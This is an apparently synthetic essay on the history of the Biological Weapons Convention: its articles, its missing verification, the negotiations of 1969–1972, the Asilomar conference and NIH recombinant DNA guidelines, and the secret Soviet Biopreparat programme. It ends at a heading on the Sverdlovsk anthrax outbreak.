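# The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, its missing verification, and the research norms that followed

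## What the Convention bans and what verification would require

The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to give up biological weapons altogether. They may not develop, make or store them, or pass them to anyone else. The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and 189 states now belong to it, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty's web page at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. It has no inspectors, and nobody is responsible for checking whether members comply.

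The Biological Weapons Convention has only fifteen articles. In a 2021 legal note for the UN, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, Tuzmukhamedov puts the treaty at barely half the length of Article VIII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. That article sets up the chemical treaty's permanent organisation, which has no counterpart in the biological treaty.

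### The ban in Article I

Article I commits each member "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents (bacteria, viruses and the like) or toxins (poisons of the kind living things make) whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means disease-preventing, as a vaccine is. Article I also bans any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed for spreading these agents and toxins in war or with any other hostile aim.

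Whether the Convention bans an agent depends on what the agent is for and how much of it there is, not on a list of forbidden germs. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

A laboratory may legally grow anthrax bacteria in a fermenter, a heated and stirred tank, to test a vaccine. If it grows the same strain to fill a spray device on an aircraft, its government is in breach as soon as development work begins, well before anyone fills the device. Keeping many kilograms of bacteria for a vaccine project that needs only grams is also a breach, even with no weapon on the premises, because no peaceful purpose justifies the excess. The fermenter itself stays legal in all these cases because the equipment half of Article I covers only items designed for hostile use.

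Because the Convention defines its ban by purpose, the ban does not go out of date. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) argues that it already covers organisms altered by gene editing and pathogens designed with AI, since any agent made for a hostile purpose is banned, however it was made. The paper also explains that a breach is hard to prove because intent is hard to prove, and that states can disagree about whether something counts as a biological weapon at all. When Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft in 1996, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the Convention did not cover insects.

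The Convention's list of forbidden acts does not include "use". An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, although several states joined it while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* therefore describes the Convention as not banning use. Tuzmukhamedov disagrees, because the Convention's phrase "never in any circumstances" rules out retaliation and members have since declared at several Review Conferences, held about every five years to assess the treaty, that any use would violate Article I. His reading seems better, since nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring or retaining it, both of which the Convention forbids.

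The ban also omits the word "research", which matters more for biologists. As the text is written, a scientist may study how a pathogen spreads through the air unless the work amounts to developing a weapon. Defensive work is legal too, including research on protective equipment and on vaccines against agents an enemy might use. The Convention therefore leaves it to others to judge a wide range of dangerous but lawful research.

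### The other duties

Article II requires a state with biological weapons to destroy them or divert the material to peaceful purposes. Article III bars members from transferring agents or equipment for weapons to any recipient, and from helping or encouraging any state, group of states or international organisation to get them. Whether that wording also covered help to terrorists was open to argument until 2004, when UN Security Council resolution 1540 separately obliged all states not to support non-state groups seeking such weapons.

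The Convention binds governments, and its bans reach individual scientists through Article IV. This article obliges each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. These measures can include criminal penalties, export controls or licensing rules for laboratories. Each state chooses its own measures in line with its constitution, so two members can both claim to comply while their scientists work under quite different laws.

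Articles V and VI deal with suspected violations. Under Article V, members consult one another, directly or through the UN, to solve problems with the treaty. If that fails, Article VI lets a member complain to the Security Council and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. The weakness of this process is that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, including one into themselves or an ally. The only formal complaint under Article VI came from Russia in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine. Article VII requires members to help any member that the Council finds to be in danger because of a violation.

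Finally, Article X obliges members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and gives them a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange". This is hard to reconcile with Article III's ban on helping others acquire biological weapons, because a fermenter sold abroad could serve either purpose, depending on what the buyer does with it. Members still disagree about such sales. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that at talks in Geneva in August 2026, exporting countries wanted to keep sovereign control over them, while importing countries wanted protection against refusals.

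### Members and secretariat

Eight states remain outside the treaty. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria signed it in 1972 but never ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel never signed it. The newest members, Comoros and Kiribati, joined in 2025.

A secretariat of about four people, the Implementation Support Unit, serves the Convention's 189 members. Members created the unit in 2006 within the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office. In 2022 they decided to enlarge it from three staff to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (2025). Its staff organise meetings, help countries to join and carry out the treaty, and collect members' yearly reports. The whole Convention costs just over $2.1 million a year, according to UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention*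 (2024), and almost two-thirds of members each pay less than $1,000 of that.

### The parts of verification

Verification means procedures by which others can check that a state keeps a treaty. It is easiest to understand as four separate tools:

- **Declaration.** The state reports what it has: sites, materials, quantities, activities.
- **Routine visit.** Inspectors go to declared sites on a regular basis and compare what they find with the report.
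- **Challenge inspection.** Inspectors go at short notice to a place that has aroused suspicion, whether or not the state declared it.
- **Investigation of alleged use.** Experts go to the scene of a reported attack, take samples and interview witnesses.

Verification arrangements were familiar when diplomats wrote the Convention. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an existing body with inspectors, and the Latin American treaty against nuclear weapons had set up its own agency. The Convention left out inspectors because of the politics of 1969 to 1972. Two decades later, the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) the fullest set of verification tools of these treaties.

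| | Nuclear (IAEA) | Chemical (OPCW) | Biological (no organisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Yes, of nuclear material and sites | Yes, of weapons and relevant industry | Yearly reports that nobody checks |
| Routine visit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Challenge inspection | In part: the IAEA can ask for a special inspection | Yes, at another member's request | No; a member can complain to the Security Council |
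| Investigation of alleged use | No | Yes | Not under the treaty; the UN Secretary-General can investigate |

The nuclear column describes members that have no nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to grant the same access. The "yearly reports" in the last column are the confidence-building measures that members agreed in 1986 to exchange. They cover laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research.

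The chemical weapons treaty has a working inspection system. In October 2026 the British government, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, welcomed the destruction that August of 42 munitions left over from Syria's former chemical weapons programme, and backed a plan for a network of laboratories that can identify toxins. Toxins fall under both treaties, so the chemical inspectors have some oversight of this one class of material that the biological treaty also bans.

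Applying chemical verification measures to biology would not be enough, because there would be less to detect. Seltzer points out in *The Seventh Review Conference* that nuclear inspection works largely by accounting for material. Lentzos (2025) adds in *Biological Weapons* that a nuclear programme gives off signs detectable at long range, and that a militarily serious chemical programme needs large plants and stockpiles visible from above. A biological programme offers little material to account for and few signs detectable from a distance. Lentzos writes that a bomb full of germs is easy to tell from a syringe full of vaccine, but that the research, production and testing behind the two are similar and sometimes identical.

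If a laboratory has declared that it grows anthrax for vaccine work, an inspector who finds anthrax in its tank learns almost nothing. She would need to know how much bacteria the vaccine work requires, how much the tank could have produced since the last visit, and where any difference went. To find out, she would have to read production records and talk to staff, which companies fear would expose their trade secrets. Even then, she could only judge whether the stated purpose is plausible, whereas a nuclear inspector may be able to identify a missing quantity of uranium.

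Bijl and two colleagues propose a system that avoids having to judge intent. Inspectors would rate each facility on four observable things: the technical risk of its work, the quality of its management, how careful or negligent it is, and its openness. The average rating would place the facility in one of four tiers, and placement in the worst tier could trigger a formal investigation. But a disciplined weapons laboratory with excellent paperwork could score better on management and care than a shabby public hospital, and the three concede that mixing accidents with violations can blur the line between them.

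### What the UN Secretary-General can investigate

The Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from 1987, is separate from the Convention. It allows any UN member to ask the Secretary-General to investigate a suspected use of chemical or biological weapons, and he can then send a team to the scene. The Mechanism has no standing inspectorate and relies on a roster filled by governments, which listed about 500 experts and 80 laboratories in 2022.

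The Secretary-General's mechanism can investigate only the alleged use of weapons. It does not cover a suspected factory, a hidden stockpile or a weapons project that has not yet hurt anyone, although Article I forbids all of these. The mechanism is also untested on biological weapons, since all three investigations so far, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, concerned chemical weapons.

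Even this tool is in dispute. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and fifteen other states asked the Secretary-General to review its procedures, which the General Assembly approved in 1990 and has not updated since, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A review could modernise the rules or weaken them, and it is unclear from the published request which its sponsors want.

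### Three versions of a claim about biologists

The Convention imposes duties on states, but there is also a claim that the treaty, or its lack of inspectors, changed how biologists work. If true, this should interest other fields that have dangerous research and no inspectors, such as artificial intelligence. The claim has three versions that differ in strength, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

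**The disrepute claim** is that the ban made weapons work shameful among biologists. The UN's disarmament office comes close to saying this when it calls the Convention "a moral compass" (UNODA 2026), and Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But the small number of states with these weapons is evidence about governments rather than biologists, and it has other possible explanations. Lentzos notes that the American military never made biological weapons part of its regular planning, even while spending heavily on them. Better evidence would be biologists who did such work openly before 1972 and refused it afterwards, citing the ban, or weapons programmes that struggled to recruit. Evidence that the shame predated the treaty, or that large numbers of scientists continued the work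 in secret, would count against the claim. The Soviet Union is a serious counterexample, because it expanded its programme after signing, at the urging of a group of its own scientists.

**The substitution claim** is that the lack of inspectors pushed responsibility onto scientists, who responded by writing codes of conduct and reviewing one another's experiments. Timing alone cannot establish this. People adopting these measures would have to have said at the time that they were acting because inspections had failed, and not because of a terrorist attack or an alarming experiment. It would also help to know whether the same people would have wanted codes even if inspectors had existed. The Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) gives some reason to think so. It called for codes for defence scientists and oversight of dual-use research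 (peaceful work whose results could also do harm), but it also argued for an international inspection body. On that view, codes complement inspections rather than replace them.

**The practice claim**, that the treaty changed everyday laboratory work, is the most demanding. To support it, someone would have to trace a particular form, training course, locked freezer or abandoned experiment back to the Convention through a national law under Article IV or a funder's condition. Surveys of whether working biologists have heard of the treaty are also relevant, though a scientist can obey a rule without knowing where it came from. A comparison with laboratories in Israel or Egypt, which never joined, would be a harder test. If their biologists handle dangerous organisms under much the same rules as everyone else, the rules probably have a source other than the Convention. The most likely source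 is biosafety, the effort to prevent accidents, which laboratories would need even if nobody had thought of biological weapons.

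## A treaty without inspectors and safety rules written by biologists, 1969 to 1976

Between 1969 and 1976, diplomats wrote a treaty against biological weapons, and molecular biologists wrote safety rules for a new way of moving genes between organisms. Both groups worried about dangerous microbes, but the people involved left good accounts of their work, which mostly describe the treaty and the rules as separate efforts.

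### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for any other country to do the same. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, circulated the terms that day in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would give up the use of all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. It would limit its programme to defensive work such as vaccines and safety measures, and the Pentagon would propose a way to dispose of the stocks. The United States would keep chemical weapons as a deterrent. Defence researchers could still study the offensive side of an agent where they needed to in order to plan a defence.

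According to the declassified papers described in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programme, which the Vietnam War had made a public issue. The government was poorly placed to answer such criticism. That October, staff preparing the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on CW–BW* admitted that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological weapons.

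The military case was that germs made poor weapons. They take days to work, the wind can spread them unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Nixon's science advisers had reached a similar view and recommended destroying the whole stockpile. In October Lee DuBridge, the chief science adviser, urged Kissinger to hurry and to publicise any renunciation widely because the public had grown cynical on the subject.

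Meselson also argued that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had more to lose than to gain by showing the world how well germs could work as weapons. Biological weapons are cheap, so they could give a poor state a power to kill that only the nuclear powers then had. By 1971 a version of this argument had become official reasoning. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger (1971) told Nixon that the United States had an interest in binding others to a policy it had already adopted alone.

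The scientists supplied much of the reasoning, and Meselson had unusual access, but the Pentagon was already partly receptive. Laird wanted the review, and by November both his department and the State Department favoured keeping only defensive research and some protection against technical surprise. Nixon also saw a political advantage. According to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have got such a result.

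The dates weaken the claim that the convention brought biological weapons into disrepute, because at least some of the disrepute came first and helped to produce the ban. Some 5,000 American scientists petitioned President Johnson against chemical and biological weapons in 1967, five years before the treaty opened for signature.

### How the investigation clause shrank

Britain had started work on a treaty before Nixon made his decision. *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* (Zanders, 2018) follows the British drafts through the negotiations in Geneva. British officials separated biological weapons from chemical ones because the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and denied that these counted as chemical warfare, while the Soviet Union opposed the intrusive inspections that a chemical ban would need. The officials did not think anyone could strictly verify a biological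 ban either, so they proposed only an inquiry after a complaint.

In a working paper of August 1968 they suggested that a body of experts under the UN investigate any well-supported allegation that a member had broken the treaty. They had considered giving the job to the World Health Organization, but the Minister of Health advised that its constitution did not allow it. He also wanted to keep the Vietnam War out of the organisation's conferences.

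At this point, American officials were the ones insisting on verification. They told the British they would feel obliged to attack any draft treaty without it, which is one reason Britain offered a discussion paper instead of a draft.

The draft came on 10 July 1969. Fred Mulley, the responsible minister, told Parliament the same day that it would ban producing and possessing biological agents of warfare as well as using them, as Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records. It had two procedures for complaints:

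- A state that believed it was the victim of a biological attack would complain to the UN Secretary-General. He would investigate without delay and report to the Security Council. A Council resolution passed in advance would give him the authority, so that no permanent member could veto an inquiry when the time came.
- A state with any other complaint, for example about a secret factory, would go to the Security Council, which would decide whether to ask the Secretary-General to investigate.

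Mulley explained that an inquiry could be automatic only in the victim's case, because a victim would let investigators in, whereas an accused state might not.

The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971, when they submitted a text on biological weapons alone, the *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Members would consult one another about problems, and a member that found another in breach could complain to the Security Council. The draft dropped the earlier ban on use and the Secretary-General's role. Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet delegate, reasoned that states could not use weapons they were forbidden to have. On that view, a special inquiry into use had no purpose.

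The Soviet Union's reasons for switching are less clear. On the day of the switch, Guhin told Kissinger in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva* that the Soviet Union had apparently switched on the assumption that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Ratification can't have been a firm condition, because the Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and the United States didn't ratify the Protocol until 1975. The Soviet government had long disliked inspections in general, and the secret weapons programme it began to expand in these years gave it another reason to avoid them.

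The American reply shows that Washington placed little value on the British procedure. Kissinger told Nixon that neither draft provided for on-site verification and that both relied on complaints and investigation through the UN. This was true, but it obscured the difference between an automatic inquiry and one that a veto could stop. He called the missing ban on use the "most significant difference" and was content to replace it with a line in the preamble. He planned to firmly reject the clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol outlawed tear gas and herbicides.

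He acknowledged that effective inspections would have to be extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and that the weapons were of "questionable utility". All the agencies therefore considered complaints to be "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". That inference is doubtful, because the only attainable system may still be inadequate. Three years earlier the same government had been ready to denounce a treaty without verification, but it had since given up its own weapons, so a treaty would now require it to give up little more.

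British diplomats did defend the automatic inquiry. Lord Lothian, a Foreign Office minister, told the Geneva conference in April 1971 that it was the most important deterrent to cheating in any proposal so far. In the same speech he said that the Secretary-General's role was not a matter of principle for Britain, which probably weakened his case. Nigeria backed the British procedure because a permanent member could otherwise use its veto to delay or prevent an investigation. The Netherlands wanted experts to establish the facts before the Security Council made any political judgement, and Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Sweden had already taken the same view.

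On 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted identical texts, which the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) reproduces. Britain refused to sponsor the joint draft and, with Canada, proposed changes within the week, according to press headlines listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. A Moroccan amendment restored the promise to assist victims, which became Article VII, but the automatic inquiry was not restored.

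In November an MP asked whether Britain would try to restore it. The minister Joseph Godber replied that the text was "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and that reopening it could put the whole treaty at risk (Hansard, 1971). The UN General Assembly approved the treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to Tuzmukhamedov.

| Text | After an alleged attack | After an allegation of a secret factory or stockpile |
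|---|---|---|
| British paper, August 1968 | UN experts investigate | UN experts investigate |
| British draft, July 1969 | Secretary-General investigates automatically | Security Council decides |
| Soviet-bloc draft, March 1971 | Security Council decides | Security Council decides |
| Convention, 1972 | Security Council decides | Security Council decides |

The right-hand column matters more for the verification gap. Britain itself gave up the independent inquiry into secret factories in 1969, two years before the superpowers agreed their text. Even if Britain's draft had survived intact, the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of a Soviet weapons plant. No version included declarations or routine visits. The bargain of 1971 removed a quick inquiry into attacks, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism supplied something close to that sixteen years later.

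The final treaty also left out a research ban that would have directly affected biologists. The British draft of 1969 had banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the treaty grew out of the Soviet-bloc text, which covered only developing, producing, stockpiling and acquiring them. A research ban would have been very hard to police, but it would have made clear to scientists that the treaty covered their work before anyone could call it weapons development.

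### Whether a weapon of little use needs inspectors

Later history gives good support to Kissinger's claim about utility. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. Cross and Carus argue that governments readily outlaw weapons that seem useless, particularly if doing so earns them diplomatic credit, and that poor utility explains the rarity of these programmes better than any taboo.

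If that is right, most members would have complied anyway, and inspectors would mostly have confirmed that they did. A state with nuclear weapons could also tolerate missing an occasional violation, since a rival's biological weapons would not change the military balance between them.

However, by Cross and Carus's count, the number of offensive programmes running at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the Convention came into force. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Cross and Carus treat it as an anomaly, which is fair as history, but an inspection system exists largely to catch anomalies. They also write that programmes often began when influential scientists persuaded a government that germs could be made into weapons, with only a vague idea of how an army would use them. If governments build such weapons without a clear military reason, the lack of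 one is weak evidence that they will stop.

The American position also contained a tension. Kissinger wanted other countries bound by a treaty but was willing not to check on them. Whether those countries had biological weapons hardly mattered if the weapons were nearly useless, but it mattered a great deal, as did catching cheaters, if they were a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, as Meselson feared. The weapons' poor utility was a reasonable ground for the United States to disarm alone, and perhaps to sign a treaty without inspectors, but it gave no assurance that the other signatories would comply.

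Kissinger's stronger argument is that inspections would have been intrusive. In 1971, neither government wanted foreign inspectors in its vaccine plants and university laboratories. This is a good explanation for why the treaty has no inspectors, but it doesn't show that the treaty didn't need them.

### What happened to the American weapons laboratories

The American laboratories changed quickly, before the treaty existed, and Congress acted even before Nixon did. A law of 19 November 1969, which Congress tightened the following October, restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of biological warfare agents, according to the government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

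Nixon extended his renunciation to toxins in February 1970. Officials had disagreed about whether the chemical or the biological half of the policy covered them. According to Wampler's documents, the toxin stock consisted of 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of another bacterial toxin that makes people violently ill, and small amounts of shellfish poison and snake venom. The arsenal also included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. In 1971 and 1972, the Army destroyed most of the arsenal at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where it had produced much of it.

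By the time Nixon sent the Convention to the Senate in August 1972, two weapons sites were already being converted to peaceful research on his orders. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the weapons research, became a cancer research centre under the National Cancer Institute. The Pine Bluff production plant became the National Center for Toxicological Research, which studies how chemicals harm living things. Nixon said the Convention would help devote biology "not to destruction but to the service of mankind", as quoted by Jimmy Byron (2012) of the Richard Nixon Foundation.

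Defence research continued at Detrick under the Army's medical institute for infectious diseases. Much more of it became unclassified, so some biologists could now publish their results and discuss them with colleagues outside. Officials argued about how much of the defensive work should remain secret, and some of it did.

The Central Intelligence Agency also ignored Nixon's order to destroy stocks. In 1975 a Senate committee found that it had kept a collection, small beside the old arsenal, which by Wampler's account included 100 grams of anthrax as well as smallpox and botulism germs. Wampler adds that such revelations, together with the permission to study offensive methods for defence, led Soviet officials to suspect that the American programme had never ended.

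Detrick passed its equipment and safety methods on to civilian biology. To protect people who grew anthrax in bulk, the Army's engineers and safety officers had developed sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, filtered the exhaust air and kept careful records of every laboratory infection. In the early 1970s molecular biologists suddenly had a use for this equipment and these methods.

### The pause of 1974

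Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different organisms. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in California had a simple method for making it. They cut a gene out with an enzyme, spliced it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and put the plasmid into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the plasmid and passed it on, including the foreign gene.

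In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, heard of the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg could not rule out harm, and he postponed the experiment.

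After Cohen and Boyer's method became known at a conference in June 1973, the scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson among them, published a letter in *Science* under the title "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily from two kinds of experiment:

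- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes for toxins, that such bacteria do not naturally carry;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

They also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting.

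The letter was about accidents, though a weapons designer might well have wanted to put a toxin gene into a hardy bacterium. Its signatories admitted that they were judging the danger with little experimental evidence either way, and thought that was a reason to wait. The pause had no legal force, but as far as anyone has established, it held, probably because it was short and specific and came from people who were giving up their own experiments.

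### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide how the paused work could restart. Several of them, now including Watson, thought the fears were exaggerated and wanted few rules or none. AI researchers later took this meeting as a model.

The organisers got agreement by asking how much containment an experiment needed instead of whether it was safe. Participants would estimate the risk of each type of experiment and match the precautions to it, postponing the most dangerous experiments. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and sealed cabinets for the highest risks. As a biological precaution, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pressed for the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that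 an escape would do no harm.

Lawyers also helped by explaining to the scientists on the last evening that anyone whose experiment injured a laboratory worker or a neighbour could be sued for damages. Several participants later recalled that this focused the scientists' attention. The next day a large majority approved the statement, though many objected to parts of it.

The NIH turned the principles into detailed rules and issued them in June 1976 as the *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The rules set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK3 required a weakened bacterial strain that had passed tests in animals and people. Scientists could use a lower level of one kind if they used a higher level of the other. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA, for instance, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.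 For DNA from most other mammals, P3 with EK2 was enough, because a virus hidden in it seemed less likely to infect humans. The rules prohibited some experiments, including cloning the genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing organisms that contained recombinant DNA.

The NIH enforced the rules through its grants. An institution that took NIH grants had to set up a biohazard committee to check its facilities and procedures, the scientist in charge had to assess the risks before starting, and anyone who ignored the rules could lose funding. Biologists therefore had to deal with a form, a committee and a containment level before an experiment began, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim about practice. The rules did not bind private companies that took no federal money.

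### Whether anyone at Asilomar discussed weapons

Biological weapons came up only briefly at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, said in his opening remarks that the technique might have great potential for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. Paul Berg, another organiser, later recalled that they had deliberately kept both weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. They had only a few days, and they wanted agreement on laboratory safety.

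A working party on plasmids, led by the microbiologist Richard Novick, raised the matter regardless. It wrote in its report to the meeting that military use might be the greatest hazard of all, and called for an international treaty to prohibit it. The Convention, which entered into force less than a month after the meeting, already covered any organism made for such use. The meeting's own statement left out the group's appeal.

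Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, was the closest thing to a personal link between the treaty and the biologists' safety rules. In August 1970 he warned the disarmament conference in Geneva that molecular biology could produce far worse weapons, and he supported a treaty to prevent it. At Asilomar he was one of the sceptics, worried that provisional advice would harden into law. His scepticism suggests that he did not see the biologists' rules as a substitute for the inspectors the treaty lacked.

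These years offer little support for the claim that scientists' safety rules substituted for treaty inspections. Berg and his colleagues acted because of particular experiments, some of them their own, and they were also anxious to avoid lawsuits and legislation. They did not cite the treaty's lack of inspectors as a reason, and the treaty was not yet in force. Their containment rules also addressed the escape of microbes, not the development of weapons. A P4 laboratory protects its staff and neighbours from a microbe just as well when the scientist using it is developing a weapon.

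## The secret Soviet programme and accusations nobody could settle, 1973 to 1992

At the very end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement written for the US Congress. The Soviet Union signed the Convention a few months later, in April 1972. The programme, which dated from 1928, violated the Convention continuously from 1975, when the Convention came into force, until at least 1992.

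### Biopreparat

Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West by 1970, particularly in genetics, and some of its leading scientists saw weapons as a way to pay for catching up. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives Yuri Ovchinnikov the main role. Ovchinnikov was a biochemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He supposedly remarked that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though the quotation may be apocryphal. However, Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many former weapons scientists for a history of the programme, and nearly all named Ovchinnikov as the man who persuaded the politicians. Several thought he had no interest in the weapons and wanted the money and influence.

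Ovchinnikov made his case while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and it advanced his career, which counts against the disrepute claim.

In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. The cover story was partly true, because Biopreparat's staff split their effort about evenly between new weapons and cures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Much of what a visitor might have seen there would therefore have been legal.

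Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the others. Estimates of its size differ partly because writers count different things:

- Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across all four parts, plus a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea.
- Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, Ken Alibek, in *Biohazard*, describes a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, with Biopreparat at its centre.
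- The Federation of American Scientists credits Biopreparat alone with some forty facilities, a dozen of them major complexes.
- CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* gives 30,000 staff at Biopreparat and another 10,000 under the Defence Ministry, but attributes the first figure only to "some accounts".

The staff figures are consistent with the "tens of thousands" that Cross and Carus give for the whole programme, but they are uncertain because most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked at Biopreparat. The military kept its own, more important part of the work separate from them.

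### Soviet suspicion of the United States

American agencies added to Soviet distrust of Nixon's 1969 renunciation. For more than a year afterwards, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year.

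*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their history that such false stories may have led to the large expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with former officials, the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, and that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention the deception. Those papers begin in 1986, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

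The lack of inspections also made it hard for the United States to prove that it had ended its own biological weapons programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the laboratories that Nixon was converting to cancer research and complained that the visit was superficial. A formal inspection might not have convinced him either, but it would have given him less reason to complain.

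### How secrecy shaped the scientists' work

In 1974 the Defence Ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own biotechnology laboratory, with an unlimited budget and the freedom to recruit 400 of the best scientists. The laboratory was supposedly meant to help Soviet basic research compete with the West, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Officially it worked on vaccines and crop protection. Pasechnik did not understand that he had joined a weapons programme until after the laboratory was running.

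Scientists who knew about the weapons had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of them told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they found this a crude appeal to patriotism. The scientists had little means of checking the claim about the United States. The programme was even more secret than the nuclear one, which Zilinskas attributes to the treaty, because it banned biological weapons while nuclear weapons were legal. Biopreparat's managers did not know who had made the main decisions or how the army planned to use their work. They learned what they could from military colleagues in relaxed moments.

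The party also controlled scientific careers and journals. Its Central Committee secretariat approved journals' editors-in-chief, and a regional committee approved the head of each laboratory. These controls applied to all Soviet science, but they left a biologist in the weapons programme with few ways to tell colleagues what he was doing. Igor Domaradskij's memoir, the first by a Biopreparat scientist who stayed in Russia, did not appear until 1995.

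The Convention did change these biologists' everyday work, but perversely, by adding another layer of secrecy. It is less clear why their superiors deceived them. Officials may have expected scientists to refuse weapons work, which would mean that the ban or an older taboo had some influence even within the Soviet programme. Or they may just have wanted fewer people who could reveal the programme to a foreign spy.

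### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

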